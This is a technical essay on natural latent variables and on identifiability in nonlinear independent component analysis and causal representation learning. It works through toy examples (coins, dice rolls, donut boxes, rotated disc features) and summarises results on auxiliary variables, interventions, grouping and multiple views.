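Wentworth's reply separated this problem from circularity. The general properties of dogs depend on which animals are dogs, and which animals are dogs depends on those properties. He compared this to a pair of equations in two unknowns. The equations x = 2y and y = x/2 are damagingly circular because they are the same equation written twice. The equations x = 2y and y = x − 3 look equally circular, but they have exactly one solution, x = 6 and y = 3. Clustering algorithms solve equations of the second kind by alternating between assigning animals to clusters and re-estimating each cluster's properties. This answers the charge of circularity,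 but the choice of axes still depends on robustness.

In the example of the three coins, robustness favors a latent only relative to an observer's coordinates. If Dana writes *a* twenty times, she can lose any eighteen of the copies and still have *a* in two places. A clustering algorithm that counts differing digits would also find *a*, because outcomes that differ only in *a* are twenty digits apart, while outcomes that differ only in *b* are one digit apart. But if Eli writes *b* twenty times, his data support *b* just as well as Dana's support *a*.

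Measuring robustness over all possible properties instead of a chosen set does not avoid this, because it favours no even split over another. The eight outcomes have 256 yes-or-no properties, counting the two that are always yes or always no. Renaming the outcomes so that a becomes b only rearranges these 256 properties, so exactly as many of them are informative about b as about a. The same is true of the majority and every other even split. Wentworth and Lorell ask for a "typical wide variety" of axes, so their answer needs some standard of what is typical.

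Wentworth thinks the local structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it, and that it makes no sense to use variables that blend the states of five distant patches of space. Recoding within a patch is harmless, for the reason given above. His view is plausible for cameras and eyes, which receive light from particular places, but physicists often use variables that are not local. Suppose two particles are either both near +10 or both near −10, with equal probability, and each position has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. It is standard in physics to describe such a pair either by the two positions or by its centre of mass and separation. If the chunks are the two positions, then which side the particles are on is very nearly an exact natural latent, containing one bit. If the chunks are the centre of mass and the separation,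 they are exactly independent, and the latent is a constant.

### A thousand rolls of a die

The latent is more robust to regrouping when the data are rolls of a die of unknown bias. A single roll reveals little about the bias, so the usual trick, according to *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, is to put the first 500 of 1,000 rolls in one chunk and the last 500 in the other. Each chunk then gives a reasonably precise estimate. Each roll can also be its own chunk under a weaker redundancy condition, which requires only that the latent can still be estimated when any one chunk is removed. Any 999 rolls give almost the same estimate of the bias, so the condition holds. But as Wentworth and Lorell note, their error bound grows with the number of chunks, and two large chunks will probably give a much tighter bound. Grouping the rolls therefore mainly improves the approximation.

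The choice of grouping hardly matters either, unless the division is very uneven, such as one roll against 999. The rolls are exchangeable, so all of the about 1.35 × 10^299 ways to divide them into two chunks of 500 have the same joint distribution as the first and second halves. Even if a fair coin decides which chunk each roll joins, the smaller chunk has more than a 99.8% chance of containing at least 450 rolls.

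Recoding does much more damage. Suppose someone records the first roll as it falls and each later roll as the number of steps up from the one before, with 1 following 6. A reader can still rebuild all the rolls in order, but can no longer tell from the last 500 entries alone which face the die favours, because a die that favours sixes and an otherwise identical die that favours ones produce each pattern of steps with the same probability.

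The natural latent over the two halves of this new record is approximately the set of chances that a roll lands 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 steps above roll 500. Either half gives a good estimate of those chances, and the halves are independent given them. But the chances do not determine the die's bias, because they do not specify what roll 500 was.

This recoding is mild, since each entry depends on at most two neighbouring rolls and only entry 501 compares rolls from different chunks. A locality requirement that rules it out must therefore exclude even a comparison of two neighbouring rolls across the boundary, not just variables that combine distant parts of the world.

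### Three boxes of donuts

Rimon's remark about chunking came from a discussion under another essay by Wentworth and Lorell. Rimon imagined three boxes of donuts arriving at an office every day, and taking one donut from each. All three boxes have the same ratio of big to small donuts. Boxes 1 and 2 also have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate, but box 3 has a different one. Rimon asked whether the extra similarity between boxes 1 and 2 means there is no natural latent, despite the common size ratio.

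Each chunk here is a long run of donuts from one box, because one donut reveals little about a ratio. If nobody knows the ratios in advance, there is no natural latent over the three boxes. A mediator would have to contain the flavour ratio of boxes 1 and 2, but the donuts from box 3 give no information about it.

Other divisions of the same donuts do have natural latents, which differ from one division to another. If the chunks are boxes 1 and 2 alone, the latent is the size ratio together with their flavour ratio. If boxes 1 and 2 are pooled as one chunk and box 3 is the other, the latent is the size ratio alone. If one chunk contains half the donuts from every box and the other contains the rest, the latent is the size ratio and both flavour ratios. A search for robust latents would find the size ratio, because it appears in all three cases, but would discard the flavour ratios, which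 are equally real facts about the boxes.

Another commenter suggested splitting each donut into a size and a flavour. The sizes then have a natural latent across all three boxes, but the flavours do not. The commenter warned that one could do the same with unrelated objects by searching for parts of them that happen to match. An algorithm given a thousand trees should return the concept of a tree, but if it is given 200 each of car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers, it should return nothing. Because almost everything is correlated with everything else, an algorithm free to split its inputs in any way will nearly always find something. Any proposal to discover the chunks by search has to prevent this.

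### Facts that no single part reveals

In the examples so far, the important facts can be read in full from a single coordinate or become clear from repeated measurements of the same kind, but many ordinary facts can't be learned either way. A commenter on the essay about dogs pointed out that you can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, a cat or an elephant. Suppose someone divides the space around an animal into tiny cells and records which atoms are in each. Learning that the animal is a dog tells them a lot about the whole arrangement but almost nothing about any one cell. Synergistic information is information that several parts provide together but none provides alone.

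Larger chunks help with dogs, and so do fragments of DNA. The commenter's harder case was a precisely engineered nanomachine in which no small part reveals what the whole is doing. An arm might be in the same position whether the machine is extracting resources or travelling. If each chunk were a complete snapshot of the machine or the dog at a different time, it would contain the relevant fact. The commenter found this approach unambitious, since many concepts seem to describe how parts combine at a single moment.

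Synergy also makes regrouping far more disruptive. Suppose Dana now records the three coins as four digits: b, whether a and b differ, c, and whether a and c differ. No single digit gives any information about a, but the first two digits determine it, and so do the last two. If those pairs are the chunks, a is the natural latent.

The other six groupings give six other latents, and no two of the seven are equivalent. In four of the six, one digit stands alone, and that digit is the natural latent because the other three determine it. When positions 1 and 3 are grouped against 2 and 4, the latent is whether b and c differ. When positions 1 and 4 are grouped against 2 and 3, it is whether the number of heads is odd (with 1 for heads). Regrouping Dana's original record could only hide a, but regrouping this one replaces a with a different fact.

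Wentworth accepted that full redundancy is the wrong condition for most everyday concepts. The weaker condition, which allows the removal of any one part, is too weak, since one could still recognise a dog after removing far more than one atom. He would like a theorem showing that if most random samples of 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise a dog, then the distribution of the atoms given the concept has some simple factored form, with an error that shrinks as the necessary sample gets smaller.

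Wentworth also conceded that the obvious version of this theorem fails. Counterexamples can be built with XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Suppose three random bits are chosen so that their combined XOR is a secret bit, and each of three parts holds a different two of them. Any two parts then hold all three bits and reveal the secret, but one part alone reveals nothing. The same method works for 1,000 parts, so that any 20, or 2%, reveal the secret and any 19 reveal nothing. Wentworth noted that such constructions need enormous variables, and suggested that a reasonable limit on the size of each variable might make the theorem hold.

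With 1,000 parts and a threshold of 20, the XOR method would need nearly 7 × 10^39 bits per part, but polynomials achieve the same threshold with about ten. Suppose the secret is a whole number from 0 to 1,008 and all arithmetic is modulo the prime number 1,009. A polynomial of degree at most 19 is chosen at random from those whose value at 0 is the secret, and part number i holds its value at i. Any 20 values determine the polynomial and therefore the secret, while any 19 are equally compatible with every possible secret. The limit would have to be below about ten bits per part to exclude this construction, and a description of one atom's position and motion can easily exceed that.

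Dogs do not store information the way secret-sharing schemes do, so a theorem might still hold under some other assumption about how ordinary matter stores it. The commenter hoped to avoid the difficulty by building concepts in layers, with molecules defined over atoms and larger structures over molecules, so that each layer would supply the chunks for the next.

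## Why data alone do not fix latent variables, and what is added

The way Dana and Eli recorded three coins determined which fact became the natural latent. In causal representation learning, there is a similar freedom in the choice of latent variables. Researchers in that field usually take the observations as given and ask which latent variables produced them.

An unknown function f turns a list of latent variables, s1 to sn, into an observation x, written x = f(s). The learner may assume only that f is smooth and invertible, so two different settings of the latent variables never give the same observation. When the latent variables are also statistically independent, the task of recovering them from x is called nonlinear independent component analysis.

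Suppose each picture in a collection shows one disc. Let s1 be the disc's size and s2 its brightness, both measured in standard deviations from the average, with s1 and s2 independent and normally distributed. Anyone who knew f could recover the size and brightness from a picture, but the learner has only the pictures.

The review *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) uses a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A program draws a normally distributed number with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is at least zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so we cannot distinguish μ = 1 and σ = 2 from μ = 2 and σ = 4, however many flips we observe.

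### Rotating the axes by 45 degrees

The disc pictures have the same problem. Define two new variables:

t1 = (s1 + s2)/√2 and t2 = (s2 − s1)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. A disc with s = (1, 1) has t = (1.41, 0). The joint density of s1 and s2 is proportional to exp(−(s1² + s2²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves that distance, so t1 and t2 are also independent standard normal variables.

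Rotating t back to s and then applying f gives a model x = f′(t) for every picture, where f′ combines the two steps and is also smooth and invertible. The coordinates are size and brightness in the first model, and a blend of the two and the difference between them in the second. Both models give every collection of pictures the same probability, even though enlarging a disc at constant brightness changes one coordinate in the first model and both in the second.

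Statisticians have long known this problem from factor analysis, where f is linear. Averages and covariances describe normal data completely, but there are too few of them to determine f. For example, four mixed signals have ten distinct variances and covariances, but the learner has to find sixteen mixing coefficients.

If f is linear, independent latent variables that are not normal can be identified up to their order, sign and scale. For example, two independent variables that are uniform between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, where the coordinates are dependent because when one is at its extreme, the other must be zero. The learner can therefore find the original axes by looking for independent coordinates. In their review, Hyvärinen and colleagues trace this result to work by Darmois and Skitovich in the 1950s and to Comon's 1994 paper.

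### Why independence is not enough when f is nonlinear

This solution fails if f can be any smooth invertible function. A construction by Darmois, which Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised slightly in 1999, shows why. Suppose we replace each person's weight with their weight percentile among people of the same height. At every height, this percentile is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, so it is independent of height. Height and percentile together still determine weight.

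One could also start from weight and use the height percentile among people who weigh the same, or start from body mass index. Each choice gives a pair of independent variables that reproduces the data, so requiring independence does not narrow the choice. Requiring non-normality doesn't either, because stretching each variable separately can give it any continuous distribution. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his work, Hyvärinen describes the solution as "highly non-unique" when the data have no temporal structure.

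Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version in which the mixing is complete. Their Theorem 1 covers any two or more independent latent variables that have a density. There are infinitely many invertible maps from the latent variables to new ones with exactly the same joint distribution, such that almost everywhere each new variable responds to a change in any of the old ones. The proof builds such a map in four steps:

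1. Replace each latent variable with its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile to the corresponding value of a standard normal variable.
3. Rotate, using any rotation that mixes every coordinate with every other.
4. Undo the second step and then the first, which restores the original distributions.

Suppose size and brightness are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a disc has the values (0.84, 0.84). Converting these to the normal scale gives about (1, 1), rotating by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), and converting back gives about (0.92, 0.50). Applied to every disc, these steps turn size and brightness into another pair of independent uniform variables, which can serve as the latent variables of a second model. A representation that separates the variables of one model mixes those of the other. Both models give the same distribution of pictures, so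 no number of pictures can establish which model is right.

### What cannot be recovered

Since f is invertible, a picture determines s, the size and brightness of its disc, and so does any faithful encoding of the picture. The data do not determine how to divide that information into separate coordinates. In the normal example, t1 has a correlation of 0.71 with size, so knowing t1 exactly still leaves half the variance of size unexplained.

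Wentworth and Lorell count two latent variables as the same if each determines the other. By that standard, the complete lists s and t are the same latent variable, but s1 and t1 are not. So whether the impossibility result affects natural latents depends on whether they are more like s and t or more like s1 and t1.

Theorem 1 covers only independent latent variables, although Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. In causal representation learning, the latent variables may influence one another, and Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, state that observational data alone are insufficient there too. One reason is that the data do not even determine whether the latent variables are related. For example, a model in which height influences weight fits the data exactly as well as one with height and an independent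 percentile.

The theorem also concerns arbitrary f, whereas real pictures come from a particular world. In a later summary, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) accept that a learning method's built-in biases might happen to favour the true variables, but their experiments give little reason to rely on this. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of images with known factors, using six methods meant to separate the factors without labels. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Much of the rest came from settings and random starting points, and a lucky run with bad settings could easily beat an unlucky run with the best ones.

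The researchers also found no way to pick out the good runs without knowing the true factors. Settings that worked on another data set beat a random choice only 59.3% of the time. Some models may have found the right coordinates, but the images alone were not enough to identify which.

### Adding a variable that changes the latent variables

*A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) divides the usual remedies into those that add information about how the distribution of the latent variables changes and those that restrict f.

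In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019) take the first approach. They assume that the learner also records an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label, a time index or the sound that accompanies a video. Each latent variable may depend on u, but the latent variables s are independent given u. Therefore, log p(s | u) is a sum of terms that each contain only one latent variable and u.

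Suppose the discs come from two workshops, and each picture has a label u that gives the workshop. In workshop A, size and brightness both have a standard deviation of 1. In workshop B, the standard deviation of size is 2 and everything else is the same. The rotated variables t1 and t2 are still independent in workshop A, but in workshop B they have a correlation of −0.6. The rotated model violates the independence assumption, so the learner can reject it. If both standard deviations had doubled, the rotation would have gone undetected, so u has to affect the two latent variables differently from each other.

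The labels also let the learner find size directly. For any picture x, compare its probability density in the two workshops:

p(x | B) / p(x | A) = ½ exp(3s1²/8)

The unknown f distorts the densities in the same way in both workshops, so its effect cancels in their ratio. A picture of an average-sized disc is half as common in workshop B as in workshop A, while a disc two standard deviations from the average is about 2.2 times as common. A learner that estimates this ratio can find how far each disc's size is from the average without knowing f, but not whether the disc is larger or smaller than average, because the ratio contains only the square of s1.

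In general, each workshop changes the spread of every latent variable by an unknown amount. Comparing another workshop with workshop A gives a weighted sum of the squares s1² to sn², so n further workshops give n sums. If the changes differ enough, these sums determine the squares up to a linear mixture. Linear independent component analysis can then separate the squares if the latent variables are also independent in the pooled data. Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch this proof for a broader class of distributions in their review.

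### How many classes are enough

The main theorem in the auxiliary-variable paper by Hyvärinen and colleagues requires 2n + 1 values of the auxiliary variable u for n latent variables. These values must have sufficiently varied effects, which the paper defines using the first and second derivatives of each latent variable's log density. Under these conditions, the learner recovers every latent variable separately, up to an invertible change of scale.

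The other theorem covers simpler distributions, called exponential families, in which u sets k parameters for each latent variable. It requires nk + 1 values of u and leaves a linear mixture to be resolved. The workshops are an example with k = 1, since only the spread changes.

| Latent variables | Values of u, main theorem | Values of u, simpler case with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | 21 | 11 |
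| 100 | 201 | 101 |

If the labels are the ten digits in a collection of handwritten numbers, the main theorem can cover at most four latent variables, and the simpler case at most nine. Handwriting surely varies in more than nine ways. The numbers of classes used in the proofs are sufficient, but fewer might be enough under other assumptions. Having many classes is not always enough either, because the variety condition fails whenever k = 1 and for normal latent variables whose mean and variance both change.

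The auxiliary variable u must also contain information that x does not. Suppose one of the observations is x1 = s1 + s2, and we use x1 as u. Given u, s1 equals u − s2, so the latent variables are completely dependent and the central assumption fails. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that a function of x cannot serve as u in general, because that would contradict Darmois's construction.

One practical way to find the latent variables is to train a neural network to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs in which u has been shuffled. The network is built so that each learned feature interacts with u separately. With unlimited data and enough variety, those features are the latent variables. In simulations with five latent variables and 65,536 data points, the method did about as well as an earlier one designed for time series.

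### Time order

A film of the discs contains more information than the same frames in random order. Suppose size changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one frame and the next, while brightness has a correlation of 0.1. Within each frame, the rotated variables t1 and t2 are still independent. But t1 in one frame has a correlation of −0.4 with t2 in the frame before, whereas size and brightness are uncorrelated at every delay. The learner can therefore reject the rotation by comparing frames.

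The two correlations in this example have to differ, because if both were 0.9, the rotated variables would also be uncorrelated at every delay. In 2014 Sprekeler and colleagues used such differences to prove identifiability for general nonlinear f. In their review, Hyvärinen and colleagues call this probably the first such proof, but they consider the requirement that the sources differ in this way unrealistic in many cases, since separate sources often have similar statistics. Hyvärinen and Morioka removed this requirement in 2017 for latent variables whose dependence over time is strong enough and far enough from Gaussian.

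Time order can also replace the workshop labels. If the spread of the latent variables changes from one stretch of a recording to the next, the stretch's number can serve as u. Early proofs assumed that the boundaries between stretches were given. Hälvä and Hyvärinen (2020) instead treated the stretches as states of a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state switches at random, so the boundaries no longer have to be given. The method still requires the order of the data, and f must stay the same throughout.

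### Interventions

Brehmer and colleagues use pairs of pictures, one taken before and one after something has changed a latent variable. The learner receives no labels, not even for which variable changed. They prove that such pairs identify the latent variables and the causal relations among them, and they test the idea on simple images, including simulated pictures of a robot at work.

The discs show why pairs help. Changing only a disc's size, from s1 = 1 to s1 = 2, raises t1 by 0.71 and lowers t2 by 0.71. Changing only its brightness also changes both t1 and t2. If size and brightness do not affect each other, the original coordinates are the ones in which each intervention changes a single number. If one latent variable influences another, intervening on the cause also changes the effect, and the argument has to allow for this.

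The pairs must also cover enough interventions. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) describes the requirement as a perfect intervention on each latent variable separately. A perfect intervention gives a variable a new random value that doesn't depend on its usual causes. Without one on brightness, for instance, the learner would lack evidence about how to separate brightness from the other variables.

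Before-and-after pairs are hard to obtain outside a laboratory or simulation because they require the same disc under the same conditions with one change. Other results use separate collections of data, each gathered under a different intervention. According to *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025), earlier proofs that did not restrict the form of f needed two sufficiently different perfect interventions on each latent variable, or twenty collections for ten variables. The paper reduces this to one intervention per variable, which may be imperfect, meaning that the variable can still depend on its causes. This result requires a valid causal order for the variables that were changed.

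*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) argues that many assumptions about interventions may be too restrictive in practice. It works with more general differences between environments, again without assuming a particular form for f.

### Restricting the function f

The remaining remedies restrict f and need no auxiliary variable, time order or pairs. Hyvärinen notes that his 1999 paper with Pajunen, best known for its negative result, also proposed an identifiable version of the problem by strongly restricting f. Identifiability therefore does not always require auxiliary variables or multiple views.

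It is hard to choose a restriction that is strict enough to identify the latent variables but still allows interesting functions. One natural restriction is that small changes in different latent variables always push the observation in perpendicular directions, by amounts that never vary. The review by Hyvärinen and colleagues proves that, when there are equal numbers of latent and observed variables, every such function is a rotation or reflection followed by a shift, which excludes all nonlinear functions. Allowing the common scale to vary from place to place admits only a slightly larger family, so researchers have looked for looser conditions. For example, Kivva and colleagues (2022) proved identifiability for functions made of linear pieces, under further assumptions about the latent variables.

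Another restriction, sparsity, limits how many observed variables each latent variable affects. Suppose three instruments measure a disc. The first gives s1, the second s2 and the third s1 + s2. Size and brightness each affect two readings, making four connections. In the rotated model, the first two readings depend on both t1 and t2 and the third depends only on t1, making five. Any other rotation that mixes size and brightness needs six. A learner that selects the model with the fewest connections will therefore choose size and brightness from the readings alone.

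This argument depends on which quantities the instruments record. Suppose the first two instead gave the sum s1 + s2 and the difference s2 − s1, which contain the same information. Size and brightness would then need six connections and the rotated variables only three, so the same preference for sparsity would select t1 and t2. Sparsity can replace an auxiliary variable, but only for a learner that already has the observations as separate coordinates.

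Some researchers also set a weaker goal than recovering the values of the latent variables. *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (2026) aims to find where latent variables are located in a causal structure and how they influence one another, using only observational data. It allows the latent variables to be causally dependent, which classical independent component analysis does not.

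### Relations between sets of data

Yao and colleagues argue that many of these results have the same basic form. They rely on several sets of data and on the knowledge that some latent variables have a property that stays the same across them. In pairs of observations made before and after an intervention, the latent variables that the intervention did not affect keep the same values. Across data sets collected under different interventions, some latent variables keep the same distribution. In a time series, some latent variables may keep the same rule for changing over time.

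Each of these is an equivalence relation, which groups together possible latent variables that count as the same for that purpose. The main theorem is that a learner recovers the shared latent variables if its representation respects the relation and keeps all the information about those variables. Yao and colleagues present 30 earlier results as special cases.

The learner recovers the shared latent variables as a block. If two sets of data share both size and brightness, the theorem separates this pair from everything else but may leave the two mixed together. To separate them, the learner needs one relation that holds for size alone and another that holds for brightness alone. Latent variables that no relation covers generally remain unidentified, though an invertible representation can sometimes recover them if they are independent of the shared ones.

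The relation must also be strong enough to exclude mixtures. Knowing only that discs in both sets are larger than average is not enough, because some blends of size and brightness could also be above average in both sets. The theorem excludes such blends by assuming that any smooth function that depends on a variable outside the shared block breaks the relation. This assumption is demanding because it covers every smooth function, not just rotations.

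The learner usually has to be told which sets of data are related. Yao and colleagues say that the relations are often known in advance, "with a few exceptions". Their theorem assumes that the learner knows which sets each relation connects, but the learner doesn't need a formula for the relation. The basic version also assumes that the learner knows how many latent variables each relation covers, although other methods can sometimes determine this number.

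The relations do not have to be causal. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues simulated three latent variables in which the first influenced the second and the second influenced the third. They then changed the distribution of the second while the third continued to respond to its old values, so the change was not a valid causal intervention. The learned block still accounted for about 86% of the variation in the first variable, 87% in the third and only 7% in the second. The unchanged distributions were enough to identify the first and third variables. Finding the causal arrows between latent variables, however, generally requires interventions or assumptions about the form of the causal relations.

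The theory does not directly cover the work on sparsity or the proofs that use auxiliary variables. Those proofs depend on differences between distributions, whereas Yao and colleagues rely on what stays the same. The two workshops illustrate both approaches. Their spreads of sizes differ, so comparing how common each picture is in the two workshops reveals how far a disc's size is from the average. Looking for a rotated coordinate with the same distribution in both workshops reveals brightness, because every other rotation mixes in some size and so has a larger spread in workshop B.

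## Identifiability from known groups and views

The workshop label in the last example was an extra variable recorded with each picture. A learner may not need such a variable if the readings come in separate groups, because each group can serve as an auxiliary variable for the others. Morioka and Hyvärinen (2024; preprint 2023) prove a theorem based on this idea in *Causal Representation Learning Made Identifiable by Grouping of Observational Variables*. Their learner is given the grouping of the readings, but no labels, time order or interventions.

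### The grouping theorem

In their model, the readings fall into M groups, X1 to XM, and the latent variables fall into M matching groups, S1 to SM. Each group of readings depends only on its own group of latent variables:

(X1, X2, …, XM) = (f1(S1), f2(S2), …, fM(SM))

The functions f1 to fM are unknown, smooth and invertible, and can differ between groups. In biology, for example, a laboratory may measure accessible DNA, gene expression and protein levels in each cell, which gives three groups. The groups can also be moments in time, if someone records the same process many times.

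In the disc example, the camera's readings depend on each disc's size s1 and brightness s2. Suppose a second instrument takes two readings of each disc, both of which blend its weight w and temperature h in some unknown way. Larger discs tend to be heavier, and brighter discs stay cooler in the sun.

Latent variables within a group may be related in any way, but the model allows only pairwise dependence between groups. In the logarithm of the joint density, each term linking groups has the form λφ(a, b), where a and b are single latent variables from different groups. No such term may contain three variables, such as size, brightness and weight. The number λ is the strength of a's influence on b, and it is zero if a is not a direct cause of b. The function φ is the same for every pair.

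This restriction can expose a learner that has rotated size and brightness into t1 and t2. In the rotated coordinates, size is (t1 − t2)/√2. If the term that links size and weight is s1²w, it becomes

s1²w = ½t1²w + ½t2²w − t1t2w

The model forbids the last term because it contains both camera variables as well as the weight. If the link were s1w instead, the rotation would turn it into (t1w − t2w)/√2, which is a sum of two permitted terms, so the learner could not reject the rotation. The logarithm of a normal density contains only squares and products of two variables, and still does after any rotation, so grouping does not help when all the variables are jointly normal.

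The theorem makes one assumption about the causal graph and another about φ. The graph assumption requires every latent variable in a group to have a link to at least one variable in another group. It also restricts the strengths of these links. Each latent variable has two lists of strengths, one for its influences on the variables in other groups and one for their influences on it. Except for lists of all zeros, no list may be a weighted sum of the others. The condition would fail, for instance, if size and brightness affected weight and temperature in the same proportions.

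Each list has one entry for every latent variable outside the group. A group that satisfies the condition therefore can't contain more latent variables than all the other groups combined. If there are only two groups, both can satisfy the condition only if they contain the same number of latent variables.

The assumption about φ requires the influence of one variable on another to be nonlinear and asymmetric between cause and effect. It also rules out influences that are a function of the cause multiplied by a function of the effect, such as s1²w. Morioka and Hyvärinen cover some influences of that form in a separate proposition, with further conditions on the graph.

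Under these assumptions, the distribution of the readings determines each latent variable in the group separately, up to the order of the variables and an invertible change of scale for each. If one group fails the graph condition, the latent variables in the others can still be recovered.

The proof generalises the calculation with t1 and t2. It compares two models that fit the data equally well and differentiates the log density with respect to one latent variable from each of two groups. This removes every term that involves only one group, including the distortions that f1 to fM introduce. Differentiating again with respect to another latent variable in the first group must give zero, because the true model has no term that contains all three. Under the two assumptions, the learned model can satisfy this only if each learned variable depends on a single true one.

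### From one group to one variable per group

Morioka and Hyvärinen point out two extreme cases. When there is only one group (M = 1), the model is x = f(s), the general problem that data alone cannot solve. The graph condition fails because there is no other group to provide links. When every group contains one reading and one latent variable, each reading is already a latent variable on a different scale. Only ordinary causal discovery remains, which means working out which known variables influence which.

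Between the extremes, a finer grouping leaves fewer latent variables in each group to be separated by the theorem. With 30 readings and 30 latent variables, a single group allows 900 possible connections between a latent variable and a reading, three groups of ten allow 300, and 30 groups of one allow 30. In the disc example, the grouping itself separates size from weight, because a function of the camera's readings can depend only on size and brightness, but the theorem is needed to separate size from brightness.

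Morioka and Hyvärinen also prove that the data determine the causal links between groups, under stricter conditions on the graph. The recovered arrows between two groups might all be reversed, because the form of φ is unknown. The theorem does not cover links within a group, but the learner can look for these with ordinary causal discovery methods once it has the latent variables.

### Telling real samples from shuffled ones

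Morioka and Hyvärinen's training method, Grouped Causal Representation Learning or G-CaRL, turns the problem into one of classification. Applied to the discs, it would work as follows:

1. Collect real samples, in which the camera's readings and the instrument's readings come from the same disc.
2. Make false samples by choosing a disc at random for each group separately, so that the picture of one disc accompanies the weight and temperature readings of another.
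3. For each group, set up a neural network that computes features from that group's readings alone. The number of features equals the number of latent variables in the group, which the learner must know.
4. Train the networks together to tell real samples from false ones. The score for each sample is a sum of terms, each of which uses either the features of one group or a single feature from each of two groups.

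Shuffling preserves the distribution within each group but breaks the relations between groups. A classifier can therefore tell real samples from shuffled ones only by using those relations, such as the tendency of large discs to be heavy. With unlimited data, the best score for a sample is the logarithm of how many times more common it is among real samples than among shuffled ones. This logarithm has the same pairwise form as the model. The networks can match this score only if their features are the latent variables, up to order and scale. The weights on the terms that connect two groups then estimate the causal links.

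### Three simulated tests

Morioka and Hyvärinen tested G-CaRL on simulated data with three groups of ten latent variables. In each group, a random three-layer neural network mixed the ten latent variables into ten readings. Two of the tests also had hidden confounders, which influence the latent variables but do not enter the readings directly.

| Test | Latent variables to recover | Hidden confounders | Samples |
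|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graph without cycles | 30 | 0 | 65,536 |
| Causal graph with cycles | 30 | 30 | 1,048,576 |
| Simulated gene expression | 30 | 30 | 262,144 |

In the first test, G-CaRL recovered the latent variables and the links between groups reasonably well, and much better than eight other methods. The φ used in this test slightly violated the theorem's smoothness conditions, so the method has some tolerance for this. More samples improved the results, while more groups, variables or layers of mixing made them worse. G-CaRL also did reasonably well when the graph had cycles, though it needed more samples. It beat the other methods on the gene data.

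The competing methods also used networks that processed each group separately. The comparison therefore shows that G-CaRL uses the groups better, but not how much the groups contribute.

The gene data came from SERGIO, a simulator whose output statistically resembles real measurements. Morioka and Hyvärinen made the interactions between genes more nonlinear than in the simulator's original settings. They also mixed the gene values with a random neural network because they knew of no realistic model for the mixing. In all three tests, the method received the correct groups.

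### Two views of the same latent variables

In Morioka and Hyvärinen's model, each latent variable belongs to only one group, but in practice several instruments often measure the same thing. In *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem*, Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues (2019) study two views that both depend on all the latent variables. The latent variables must be independent of one another. The Rosetta Stone helped scholars read Egyptian because it carried the same decree in Greek, which they knew. Gresele and colleagues ask what one could learn if both languages were unknown.

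A second view does not always help. If two cameras photograph each disc without noise, the second picture is a function of the first. The unknown functions for both cameras can then absorb any rotation of size and brightness, so the second picture rules out nothing that the first allows.

Gresele and colleagues therefore add noise to at least one view. The noise changes each latent variable separately before the camera mixes them, so the noise in size does not depend on brightness. The noise must also satisfy a condition they call "sufficiently distinct views", which closely resembles the variety condition for auxiliary variables. For D latent variables, it requires 2D values at which certain first and second derivatives of the log density form linearly independent vectors.

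Adding normal noise to each latent variable does not meet this condition. Suppose size and brightness are independent standard normal variables, and each receives independent normal noise with the same spread. Then the rotated variables t1 and t2 are also independent standard normal variables with independent normal noise of that spread, so the rotated model fits both views just as well.

When the condition holds and one view has no noise, a learner can recover each latent variable from that view, up to an invertible change of scale. If both views are noisy, the learner recovers the noisy version of each latent variable that generated each view. As the noise in one view shrinks to zero, the version recovered from that view approaches the true value, again up to an invertible change of scale. For an unlimited number of views with additive noise, Gresele and colleagues also give conditions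 under which the learner can recover the true values up to a shift and a change of scale.

Observations of one process at two successive moments can also serve as the two views, which connects the result to the earlier proofs that use time order. Here, though, the two views may come from different instruments with different mixing functions.

### What a set of views shares

Different instruments rarely respond to exactly the same latent variables. An X-ray may show a broken bone, for example, while a blood sample shows an infection. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu et al., 2024) allows each view to depend on a different subset of the latent variables, and the latent variables may influence one another.

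The shared block for a set of views contains the latent variables that affect every view in the set. Yao and colleagues prove that a learner can recover exactly this block, up to an invertible map. As in the later work, the variables in the block may remain mixed with one another.

Their example has four views and six latent variables. View 1 lacks variable 6, view 2 lacks variable 4, view 3 lacks variable 5, and view 4 lacks variable 3.

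| Views used together | Latent variables in the shared block |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 1, 2, 6 |
| All four | 1, 2 |

Variables 1 and 2 affect every view, so they appear together in every shared block, and the learner cannot separate them by comparing blocks. Variable 3 is in a block with 1 and 2 but is missing from the block that all four views share. The learner can isolate such a variable if it is independent of the others.

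The training method gives each view its own encoder, a neural network that computes a representation. It rewards the encoders for producing the same output for inputs from the same event, and for spreading their outputs evenly over the available range. An encoder cannot include information that is missing from the other views, because the other encoders could not match it. This constraint is close to the redundancy condition for natural latents. Spreading the outputs prevents the encoders from all producing the same constant or leaving out part of the shared block.

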